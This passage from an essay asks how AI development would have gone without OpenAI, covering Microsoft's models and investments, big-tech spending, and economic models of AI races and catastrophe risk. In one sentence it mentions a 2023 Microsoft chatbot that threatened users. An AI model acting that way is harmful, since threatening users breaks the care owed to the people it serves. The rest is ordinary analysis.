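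OpenAI would therefore very probably have survived without the grant. It might have hired fewer people or dropped a project, which could have mattered if the project was Radford's. But his early language models cost little compared with Dota and the robot hand, so they were not the obvious choice to cut.

The grant may have helped OpenAI's reputation more than its budget. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement of its claim to be working on safety. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. This endorsement could have encouraged people who worried about AI to join OpenAI, and such people did much of the work on GPT-3 and RLHF. But the grant cannot explain the most important cases, Amodei and Christiano, who had already joined.

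### The companies that came out of OpenAI

Anthropic is the most important company founded by former OpenAI staff. Its founders include Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann, the first two names on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, the first two on OpenAI's paper on scaling laws.

Anthropic's early models are not independent evidence that somebody else would have built what OpenAI built, because the group that made them had learned how at OpenAI, using OpenAI's computers, and already knew that the method worked. The models show that a small group could repeat the work with new investors. Anthropic's later models contain many of its own ideas, but the company might not exist if its founders had never worked together.

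OpenAI's possible effect on the pace of AI is therefore larger than the effect of its own products. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. If nobody had founded OpenAI, Anthropic might not have existed either, unless Amodei had left Google to start his own company.

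## What Microsoft would have done without OpenAI

Without OpenAI, Microsoft would have had more money and better reasons to build giant language models than any company except Google. It owned one of the world's largest cloud businesses and a search engine that was far behind Google's. But in July 2019 it chose to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. What it would probably have done instead depends on why it made that choice and how good its own researchers were.

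### The email of June 2019

Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed Nadella and co-founder Bill Gates on 12 June 2019, six weeks before the company announced the investment. The exchange, Nadella and Scott's *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019), became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google, with large parts blacked out.

Scott admitted that he had been dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain competed at what he called game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when they used the computing systems they had built for games to train language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy. His example was BERT, whose design Google had published. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of the larger version because its computing systems weren't good enough. Google had had BERT for at least six months before Microsoft started, which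 gave Google a year to put the model into products and start on bigger ones.

Scott saw that Google Search had gained 10 percentage points on one of the question-answering measures Microsoft tracked, and that Gmail's automatic completion was getting "scarily good". Microsoft's core deep-learning teams were very small, and he judged the company to be "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Microsoft had struggled to train the larger version of BERT, which had less than a quarter as many parameters as GPT-2, so it was not ready to start on a model like GPT-3.

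Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the finance chief, the same day, and told her it explained "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024) credits the exchange with eventually starting Microsoft's investment in AI. But Nadella's reply suggests he already wanted the deal and was glad to have an argument to show Hood.

In the public parts of the email, Scott was mostly worried about Google. Google would probably have had something like BERT anyway, so Microsoft would still have discovered that it was behind, but it would not have had OpenAI to invest in.

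### What Nadella told the court

Nadella testified about the investment on 11 May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) quotes him as proud that "we took the risks when no one else was willing" to sponsor OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported his testimony that Microsoft had sold OpenAI computing at reduced prices early on and expected promotional advantages in return. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

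By the last of these investments, Microsoft expected a large profit. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023 that set the $92 billion target.

Musk's lawyers also showed the jury an email from April 2022 in which Nadella worried that Microsoft would become the next IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. In the 1980s IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computer from Microsoft, which then became the more powerful company. Nadella's fear better explains why Microsoft later wanted its own models than why it invested in OpenAI, though The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’* treats it as the reason for the whole $13 billion. Nadella wrote the email almost three years after the first investment, and he was worried about depending on OpenAI, whereas Scott had been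 worried about falling behind Google.

Microsoft was a defendant, so Nadella had an interest in presenting the company as a generous sponsor that had stepped in when others refused. But if he was right that nobody else would pay, another lab seeking $1 billion in 2019 would have struggled to raise it.

### Microsoft's own large models

Microsoft's engineers were already working on the weakness that Scott described. In October 2019, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, presented a way to train models that are too big for the memory of one chip. A parameter takes up 2 bytes. During training, the program also needs 2 bytes for the latest correction to that parameter, and 12 bytes for a more precise copy and a running record of past corrections. The total is

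memory = (2 + 2 + 12) bytes × number of parameters

At 16 bytes per parameter, training GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, takes 24 gigabytes of memory, though the model itself takes up only 3. A large graphics processor of the time had 32 gigabytes, and the calculations needed some of that too. The simplest way to use many processors is for each to keep a full copy of everything and work on different text. ZeRO instead divides the data among the processors, which send each other the pieces they need. A trillion-parameter model needs 16 terabytes, or about 16 gigabytes on each of 1,024 processors. The processors have to exchange about 50% more data than with the simpler method.

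ZeRO became the core of DeepSpeed, training software that Microsoft gave away. By the spring of 2020, before OpenAI published GPT-3, Rajbhandari and colleagues could efficiently run models with 170 billion parameters, almost exactly GPT-3's size. They reached about 15 quadrillion operations a second on 400 processors with a somewhat smaller model. Training GPT-3 at that speed would have taken about eight months, or two months with four times as many processors if the software remained as efficient.

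Less than a year after Scott's email, Microsoft had software that could train a model the size of GPT-3. It also had suitable hardware, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, though Microsoft might not have built one like it without the partnership. But its engineers were testing the software's speed and did not train a model of that size to completion.

The largest model they did finish was Turing-NLG, with 17 billion parameters. Microsoft announced it on 10 February 2020, according to BigDATAwire's *Microsoft Details Massive, 17-Billion Parameter Language Model* (2020). The company wanted it to answer search questions directly, summarize documents and emails, and help people write in Office. Microsoft's *Turing-NLG* argued that training one big model for many tasks was more efficient than training a new model for each, which is close to the idea behind GPT-3. DeepSpeed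 let the developers train the model on 256 processors instead of 1,024. Only a small group of academics could try it.

Turing-NLG read about 157 billion tokens, so by the usual estimate its training took

6 × 17 billion × 157 billion ≈ 1.6 × 10²² operations

or about a twentieth of GPT-3's. It was also clearly weaker. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, Brown and colleagues give Turing-NLG's score as 68.0% and GPT-3's as 76.2%, or 86.4% when GPT-3 had seen some worked examples. With examples, even a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat Turing-NLG's score. That comparison is a little unfair, because the examples make it clear that the answer is a single word, and Turing-NLG's score is from a test without them.

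Without GPT-3, Turing-NLG's results might even have discouraged Microsoft from building much larger models. Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Nvidia's best model but scored only 1.5 points higher on LAMBADA. Brown and colleagues cite researchers who concluded from this that much larger models were not the way forward, but GPT-3's results showed that they were wrong.

Microsoft's next giant model followed GPT-3 closely. In October 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a dense model with 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) describe training it on Nvidia's own supercomputer. They wanted to learn how to train models of that size and to help other researchers do so. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model when it was given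 examples.

| Test | Task | GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Guess the last word of a passage | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| BoolQ | Answer yes-or-no questions about a passage | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| RACE-h | Answer questions from English exams | 46.8 | 47.9 |
| Winogrande | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the likeliest continuation | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| PiQA | Choose the sensible way to do an everyday task | 82.3 | 83.2 |
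| ANLI, round 2 | Decide whether one statement follows from another | 34.0 | 39.6 |

Megatron-Turing's gain over GPT-3 is less than 1.2 points on four of the seven tests, although its training took about 2.7 times as much computation. One reason is that Megatron-Turing was trained on only about half a token per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on 1.7, which was already too few.

Megatron-Turing drew on OpenAI's work. Smith and colleagues cited GPT-3 as an example of what larger models could do, and used GPT-3's published settings to choose how much to adjust their own model at each training step. Rewon Child, one of Nvidia's researchers on the project, had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. Microsoft also already had an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology, so it had little reason to turn Megatron-Turing into a product.

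### Build, buy or stay with search and Office

Without OpenAI, Microsoft's easiest path would have been to keep improving its existing products. Google's progress in search and email gave Microsoft a reason to train better language models for Bing and Office, and each new model could have paid for itself. Microsoft could have built a model as large as GPT-3 this way, since it went from struggling with BERT to training Turing-NLG in about a year. But Microsoft presented Turing-NLG as the next step after models like BERT and GPT-2. Without GPT-2, BERT would have been the main example to follow, and Microsoft might have spent several years on models that were good at understanding text but couldn't write it.

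Microsoft could also have looked for another laboratory to fund, but in 2019 there was nothing quite like OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind, Anthropic did not exist yet, and AI21 Labs was a small start-up. Microsoft has since shown that it is willing to buy expertise. In March 2024 it hired Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder, and most of the staff of his start-up Inflection, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. But it made both deals after ChatGPT. Scott had taken little interest in these laboratories until they had impressive language models, so a smaller laboratory founded by Brockman or Amodei would probably have needed such a model to get much attention from Microsoft.

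The third possibility is that Microsoft would have built a giant general-purpose model itself. Its record from 2020 to 2024 makes this look less likely than it was, because a company that can license GPT-3 and GPT-4 has little reason to spend heavily on building a competitor. Microsoft would also have risked far less than Google by releasing a chatbot that reduced everyone's income from search advertising, because Bing had a small share of the search market. Its experience with Tay, its earlier chatbot, might have made it hesitate, but in February 2023 it launched a chatbot that threatened users.

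Microsoft would most likely have continued with Bing and Office for the first few years and gradually made its models larger. It would have built something like GPT-3 later than OpenAI did, and probably after Google, but it might have been quicker than Google to release it.

### Microsoft on its own since 2025

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI stopped it from pursuing AGI independently until October 2025. Shortly before this restriction ended, Microsoft AI, the division that Suleyman runs, released MAI-1-preview, the first large language model it had trained entirely by itself. In August 2025 the model ranked 13th for text on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), behind models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Microsoft had trained it on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 processors, according to Dataconomy (2025).

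Ten months later Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1, a sparse reasoning model that uses 35 billion of its about a trillion parameters on each token. It solved 52.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a hard programming test. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) puts this result alongside Claude Opus 4.6. In July Microsoft began using its own models for some features that had relied on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026). Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, called self-sufficiency a long-term mission in an interview with Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026).

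In October 2026 Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a pretrained model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Suleyman told employees that it was better than the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had used a quarter as much computation. A month later he was more modest in public. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he gave its score on OpenAI's text-prediction test as 0.819, "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models.

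In 14 months, Microsoft therefore went from 13th place to nearly matching a recent OpenAI model, at least at predicting text. It had enormous resources, but it also had them in 2019, when it needed six months to copy BERT. The main differences were that it now had a large team devoted to the work and that everyone knew what to build.

Much of this knowledge was public. *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how Microsoft AI chose its model's design by training a "ladder" of smaller models and fitting a scaling law to the results. Microsoft AI credits the method to OpenAI's work on scaling laws and DeepMind's later correction to it. To judge a new design, the developers divided the computation the old design would need to reach the same error by the computation the new one used, so a score above 1 means the new design is more efficient. One variant scored 0.94 when they counted operations but only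 0.73 when they counted training time, so they did not adopt it.

Microsoft also used OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because it worked with Microsoft's existing tools. But the arrangement of attention layers came from Google's Gemma 3, the rule for sharing work among experts came from GShard, and a way to reduce communication between chips came from Nvidia. By 2026, OpenAI was only one of several sources a newcomer could learn from.

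The developers emphasize that they did not train MAI-Thinking-1 on the output of other companies' models. But Microsoft may still have learned a lot from OpenAI. It had run OpenAI's models in its own data centres for years, and Suleyman used confidential technical information about them to make his comparison. Nobody outside the two companies can tell how much time this saved. Microsoft's recent speed is good evidence that it would have followed quickly once somebody else had shown the way, but little evidence of when it would have begun on its own.

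### Would other companies have spent as much?

The partnership and ChatGPT could also have sped up AI by persuading other companies to spend more. The table shows how much four companies spent on property and equipment, in billions of dollars, according to their annual reports. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June.

| Company | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 17 | 61 | 64 | 53 | 83 |
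| Alphabet (Google) | 24 | 25 | 31 | 32 | 53 |
| Meta | 15 | 19 | 31 | 27 | 37 |
| Microsoft | 14 | 21 | 24 | 28 | 44 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $126 billion that year, about $112 billion in 2023 and $173 billion in 2024, and all three spent much more in 2025. A delay is to be expected, because a data centre takes a year or more to plan and build, but it means the timing alone can't prove that ChatGPT caused the rise.

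How large ChatGPT's effect on spending looks depends on what one assumes would have happened without it. Alphabet's spending grew by about 10% a year from 2019 to 2022. At that rate it would have reached $38 billion in 2024, about $14 billion less than Alphabet actually spent. The same calculation for all three companies together gives $219 billion in 2024, far more than they actually spent, which would make ChatGPT's effect look negative. The combined trend is misleading because Amazon built a huge number of warehouses during the pandemic and then cut back.

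These figures therefore include much spending unrelated to chatbots, such as warehouses, offices and servers for ordinary cloud customers. Some of the AI spending also had other causes. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta ordered many of its graphics processors in 2022 to recommend short videos, because it was losing viewers to TikTok. It ordered more than it needed in case another use came up, and could then use the extra processors for language models. Google had been buying and designing AI chips for its own products for years, and trained PaLM before ChatGPT existed.

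Still, general growth and short videos are unlikely to explain the whole increase since 2023. Interest rates had risen sharply and these companies were all laying off staff that year, so without ChatGPT their spending might well have stayed flat for longer. Amazon and Google also began to copy Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI. In the autumn of 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google up to $2 billion. Before ChatGPT, no large company except Microsoft had invested that much in an independent AI laboratory.

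Microsoft's 2019 partnership with OpenAI had no visible effect on rivals by itself. Amazon, Google and Meta all knew about Microsoft's $1 billion investment, but none made a similar deal in the next three years. The partnership mattered mainly because it paid for the computers behind GPT-3 and its successors, which made ChatGPT possible. ChatGPT then gave companies evidence that people would use and pay for such models.

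Without OpenAI, Google and Meta would probably still have increased their spending on AI during the 2020s, because AI was already improving their advertising and recommendations. Amazon had less reason to, since it mostly sells computing to other companies and would have had to wait for them to want AI. None of the three would have had much reason to spend tens of billions of dollars more on language models before somebody released a popular one.

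## What formal models say about adding a competitor

One reason to think AI would have advanced more slowly without OpenAI is that a company with no close rivals can be careful without being overtaken. Researchers, mostly economists, have made this argument precise with mathematical models of technology races. The models can't show what Google would have done, but they show which facts about 2015 matter most, such as how many laboratories were already competing and how much each would have minded another winning.

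### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016), which predates OpenAI by two years. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every level equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level builds its AI first. Capability mostly decides the race if μ is large, but if μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable one by taking fewer precautions.

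The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions don't affect this risk. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility towards the other teams. A team doesn't care who succeeds if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

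Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then face the same decision, so they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/n. In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its safety level alone. To find the equilibrium level, let one team reduce its safety by a tiny amount d.

Its chance of winning goes up by d/μ, because that is the chance that its best rival was ahead by less than d. Each extra win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, since the team gets a success of its own instead of a rival's. The benefit is therefore d × se/μ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by d. The cost is d/n. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives

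se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

If μ/(ne) is more than 1, the teams choose total safety. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

The formula applies only to two or more teams. A single team wins whatever it does, so it has no reason to take any risk and chooses s = 1. The table gives the probability of a disaster, 1 − s, when μ is 0.6.

| Teams | High hostility (e = 1) | Low hostility (e = 0.25) |
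|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 85% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 52% |

When the teams are hostile, adding a second causes most of the harm and adding a fifth causes little more. When they are fairly friendly, adding a second causes no harm, but adding later ones does. The percentages depend on the value chosen for μ, which nobody can measure for AI.

### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

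Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. The two fairly friendly teams in the table choose total safety when neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If each learns only its own, the paper's formulas give a 68% probability of disaster. A team that finds out it is weak cuts its precautions, since it would probably lose otherwise. This brings its score closer to a stronger team's, so the stronger team has to cut its precautions too. In this example the teams' capabilities can differ by up to 0.6, but their scores differ by at most 0.12, so a small cut in safety can decide who wins.

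If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 36%. The leader then needs only enough speed to discourage the other team, and if it is far enough ahead, it can take every precaution. In the model, the teams are always safest when they know neither capability. Knowing both can be more or less dangerous than knowing only their own, depending on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters.

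Adding teams can even make a race safer. If hostility is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when μ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% when μ is 5. Only weak teams take risks when μ is 5, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

These results partly depend on the rule that the team with the highest score always wins, even by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two countries. In their version the chance that the leader wins is

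1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. With m at 10, a lead of 0.1 wins 73% of the time, and with m at 50 it wins 99% of the time. If there is no luck at all, their formula for teams that know nothing becomes μ/(2e), the same as in the older model. With more luck, a team gains less by cutting its precautions, so it takes more of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race is usually safer when both sides know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. The exception is a very decisive race, where two sides that discover they are close will give up a lot of safety to get ahead. They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's technology matters, the greater the danger, because each side relies on the other's precautions. This version seems closer to modern AI, since several companies release powerful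 systems within months of each other.

### OpenAI as the extra team

How much OpenAI's entry mattered in this kind of model depends on who counts as a team. In 2015 Google had several capable competitors, but hardly anyone except DeepMind was openly trying to build AGI. If only laboratories aiming at AGI count, OpenAI raised the number of teams from about one to two, which is the most harmful step in the high-hostility column. If Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all count, OpenAI was the fifth team and added three percentage points.

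The smaller count is probably better for the first few years, since Facebook wasn't trying to build general systems and so had no reason to skimp on precautions to beat DeepMind to them. The larger count becomes more reasonable once general systems start to look profitable.

OpenAI also brought more hostility. Its founders wrote to each other about preventing a dictatorship, which puts them close to e = 1. The leaders of Facebook and Microsoft did not, though they would have disliked losing business to Google. In the table, adding a fifth team that is as friendly as the other four raises the risk from 40% to 52%. If its arrival also makes all five teams as hostile as possible, the risk rises to 88%, and hostility accounts for three-quarters of the total increase. This is an extreme case, since one hostile newcomer need not make everybody else hostile, but Hassabis was angry when two guests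 from DeepMind's safety board turned out to be backing a rival.

OpenAI's charter suggests lower hostility, because it promises to help a careful rival that is close to AGI. A laboratory that fully meant this would have a hostility near zero, but OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind enough for the promise to lower OpenAI's hostility much.

OpenAI's effect on information is harder to judge. Armstrong and colleagues wrote in 2013 that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capability. GPT-3 and OpenAI's scaling laws reduced this ignorance. Google could see that it had most of what it needed and that OpenAI was ahead in using it. In the original model, this knowledge would make the race more dangerous. In a version with a realistic amount of luck, it might have made the race safer than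 if each company had known only about itself, though perhaps still not as safe as when they were all ignorant.

A team that takes fewer precautions presumably finishes sooner, but the model doesn't show when it would finish or how much time it would save, which could be a week or ten years.

### How much sooner a fifth laboratory gets there

A simple discovery race can supply the dates. Suppose every laboratory has a 5% chance of making some discovery in any given year, however long it has been trying. The average wait with n laboratories is

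1 / (1 − 0.95ⁿ) years

With four laboratories, the expected wait is 1/0.185, or about 5.4 years. With five, it is 1/0.226, or about 4.4 years, so the fifth laboratory brings the discovery forward by about a year. A second laboratory makes a much bigger difference, cutting the wait from 20 years to about 10.

This assumes that the fifth laboratory takes nothing from the others. OpenAI hired people who would probably have worked at Google or DeepMind. If half of the fifth laboratory's strength comes from the existing four, the total equals four and a half laboratories instead of five, and the discovery comes only about half a year sooner. If all of its strength comes from them, the date does not change.

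The laboratories may also differ in their approach. Suppose the four older ones are working on less promising ideas and have only a 1% chance each, while the newcomer still has 5%. Adding the newcomer then cuts the average wait from about 25 years to 11. People who stress OpenAI's belief in scaling have roughly this case in mind.

But a constant yearly chance is a poor assumption for a discovery that depends on computers, which keep getting cheaper. Suppose instead that each laboratory's chance starts out tiny and doubles every two years. A fifth equal laboratory raises the total chance by a quarter. The other four would have reached the same total by themselves after

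2 × log₂(5/4) ≈ 0.64 years

so the newcomer saves less than eight months, however distant the discovery is. Even a newcomer five times as likely to succeed as each of the others saves only a little over two years, instead of the fourteen in the previous example. Both figures depend on the doubling time, which is invented here.

The existing laboratories might also change their efforts when a competitor arrives. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) traces this question back to two economic models. In Glenn Loury's 1979 model, companies pay for their research at the start, and each spends less when it has more rivals because its chance of winning is smaller. In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption, letting companies pay for as long as the race lasts, and found that each spends more when it has more rivals. Their model fits AI companies better, because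 these companies pay for researchers and chips year after year and can buy more at any time. If so, counting laboratories understates a newcomer's effect, because the existing ones also spend more.

### Why a monopolist might wait or hurry

These models treat all competitors as alike, but Google differed from OpenAI in already owning a very profitable search engine. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why a monopolist has less reason to innovate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that search earns Google 100 a year, and that a chatbot would earn 120 but replace search completely. Google would gain only 20 a year by launching the chatbot, while an outsider that took over the whole market would gain 120.

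Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market. In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption. Suppose that if a newcomer launches a chatbot first, Google earns 60 a year and the newcomer earns 40. Together they earn less than the 120 a monopolist would, because competition forces them to charge less or offer more. Google would lose 60 a year by not being first, while the newcomer would gain only 40 by being first. Google should therefore be willing to spend more than the newcomer, and might win even if it is worse at research.

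Arrow's argument describes Google's position before ChatGPT well, when nobody was taking customers away from search. A chatbot offered little extra profit, and Google's staff were also worried about false answers and the company's reputation. Gilbert and Newbery's argument fits what happened afterwards, when Google suddenly had much to lose and announced Bard within ten weeks. On this account, OpenAI sped Google up mainly by making the threat to search believable. Any other company that attracted enough users could have done the same, though Character.AI had attracted too few.

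Gilbert and Newbery also pointed out that a monopolist may patent an invention to keep others out and then leave it unused. Google built chatbots without releasing them, but it had not kept others out, since it had published the transformer and OpenAI was free to build on it. Google also had little reason to rush for a patent, because being first to invent a chatbot gave it no exclusive right to sell one.

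Salant (1982), in a comment on Gilbert and Newbery's article, objected that a patent can be sold. If a newcomer is better at research, it can win the race and sell the result to the monopolist, so the monopolist doesn't have to outspend it. Large technology companies often acquire research this way. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2024 it licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its two founders. Without OpenAI, Google might have let start-ups take the risks and then bought the best of them. Google could hardly have bought OpenAI, whose founders had set it up to keep AGI away from Google.

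Nobody knows in advance when research will succeed, and in 1983 Jennifer Reinganum showed that this uncertainty can bring back Arrow's conclusion even when newcomers are trying to enter. The monopolist keeps its old profits until someone succeeds, so speeding up its own research may only end them sooner. It therefore invests less than a newcomer does in an invention big enough to replace the old business. This fits the years before GPT-3, when a good chatbot might have been 3 or 30 years away. By 2023 the uncertainty had mostly gone, and Google knew that a popular chatbot was possible and that another company had one.

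Competition can also slow down a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies launch too early when being first is a large advantage, but that they may also wait to learn from a rival's experiment. Without OpenAI, Google and Microsoft might each have preferred to let the other launch a chatbot first and make the embarrassing mistakes, as Microsoft already had with Tay.

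### Whether two competitors are worse than five

Recent models differ on how much each additional competitor matters, and one reverses the usual answer. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) describes companies that choose how tightly to restrict a technology. If any company loosens its restrictions past some unknown point, the technology causes a catastrophe, so the company with the loosest restrictions determines whether one happens. If none happens, companies with looser restrictions are more likely to win.

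A single developer is the safest case here too, but two competitors are the worst, and further ones make the outcome safer. With N equal competitors, the amount by which a small loosening of restrictions improves a company's chance of winning is proportional to

(N − 1)/N²

which is 0.25 for two competitors, 0.19 for four and 0.16 for five. In a crowded field a small advantage is less likely to change who wins. The expected prize is also smaller, while the catastrophe is as bad as ever. The formulas imply that two is the worst number only if companies value winning less than they fear the catastrophe. If they value it more, three can be worse than two.

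In Polborn's model, every company also ends up as reckless as the one that most wants to win, because a more careful company would fall behind without making the world any safer. OpenAI's entry could therefore have made things worse, even as the fifth competitor, if its leaders wanted to win more than anyone at Google, Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu. Musk's emails about being "whipped" by DeepMind suggest that at least one of OpenAI's leaders did.

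Polborn reached a different conclusion a year later in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models companies dividing their resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting a fixed amount of resources among more companies makes each one put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. According to UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda's explanation is that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

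The newer model lets the arrival time of AGI vary, so it bears more directly on whether OpenAI sped up AI progress. But OpenAI also increased the total resources in the field instead of just dividing a fixed amount. It brought in money from Musk and Microsoft, and after ChatGPT it helped persuade investors to spend much more. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving every company more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, so the extra money should have added to the acceleration.

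### A race measured in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns dates to a race near the end of AI development. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI is better than human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing to use to make its AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but leaves less time for safety research.

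A laboratory in this model will accept another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total danger by enough. With N laboratories, the reduction it requires is

N × r + (N − 1) × k

where r is the monthly cost of waiting for its profits, 0.25%, and k is the value of a month's lead over one rival. Each laboratory bears only a fraction of the danger it creates, which is why r is multiplied by N. A laboratory with no rivals bears all of it and has no prize to lose, so it requires only 0.25%.

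| Laboratories | Danger reduction required per month of delay | Computing spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Gan's figures in the top row are for laboratories that all obey a common rule, but they also apply to a single laboratory, which would make the same calculation. Adding a second laboratory shortens the period by more than three years, and adding a third shortens it by almost ten months more. A fifth makes no difference, because four laboratories already spend everything they can on capability. These reductions come entirely from stronger incentives to hurry, whereas in the simple discovery race they came from having more people who might get lucky.

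The figures are only illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the value of a lead so that three laboratories would devote half their computing to capability. With a 25% chance of catastrophe, a common rule still slows the race, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference. The model's laboratories also earn nothing from customers during the race, whereas real ones fund much of their research with customer revenue or with investment that depends on it.

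The period Gan describes also comes long after the events of 2015 to 2022. In his model, a monopolist slows down because it knows that finishing AGI is dangerous and that each month of safety research reduces the danger. Google had no comparable reason to delay a chatbot in 2020. Gan finds that if laboratories learned nothing about safety over time, they would not slow down, whether they competed or followed a common rule. His results suggest that a Google without rivals might have been much more careful near AGI, but they give little reason to think it would have been slower to reach GPT-3.

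### When rivals can hold back

Adding a competitor does not necessarily make companies less careful. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies whose research risks a disaster that would end both their profits. Each can stop its research for good at any time, and the other sees this immediately. In this model, two competitors never stop earlier than a monopolist would, but they may stop at the same point.

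If each further year of progress raises a company's profits by 10%, whatever its rival has achieved, a monopolist continues until the yearly risk of disaster from further research reaches 10%. A company with a rival weighs the same gain against the same risk, so it stops at the same point. Competition takes the technology further only when a rival's progress makes a company's own progress more valuable, as it does when customers mostly choose the best product.

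This restraint depends on openness and trust. If news that a rival has stopped arrives too slowly, both companies may continue until disaster strikes, and they always do if they trust each other too little. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by the same economists, models companies that can change speed whenever they like while safety research advances steadily. When disaster seems unlikely, they always race. At intermediate levels of risk they may either race or hold back, and at high levels only holding back is stable. Hidden progress makes restraint harder because a company can build up a lead before its rival responds.

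OpenAI and Google were in a poor position to restrain each other on either count. Before 2020 few people at either company thought disaster was close, and OpenAI's founders assumed from the start that they could not trust Hassabis. OpenAI was fairly open in those years, but it became more secretive once its models were commercially valuable.

Gan makes a stronger case for openness. If every laboratory published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead, and they would all slow to the pace that a common rule would set. In *Racing to the Precipice*, telling rivals how capable one is raises the risk, but that is different from sharing discoveries. Gan's argument gives some support to Musk's original plan for an open-source laboratory, but openness works this way only if every laboratory takes part. Google could copy what OpenAI published and keep its own best work private, which is close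 to what Karpathy warned Musk about in 2018.

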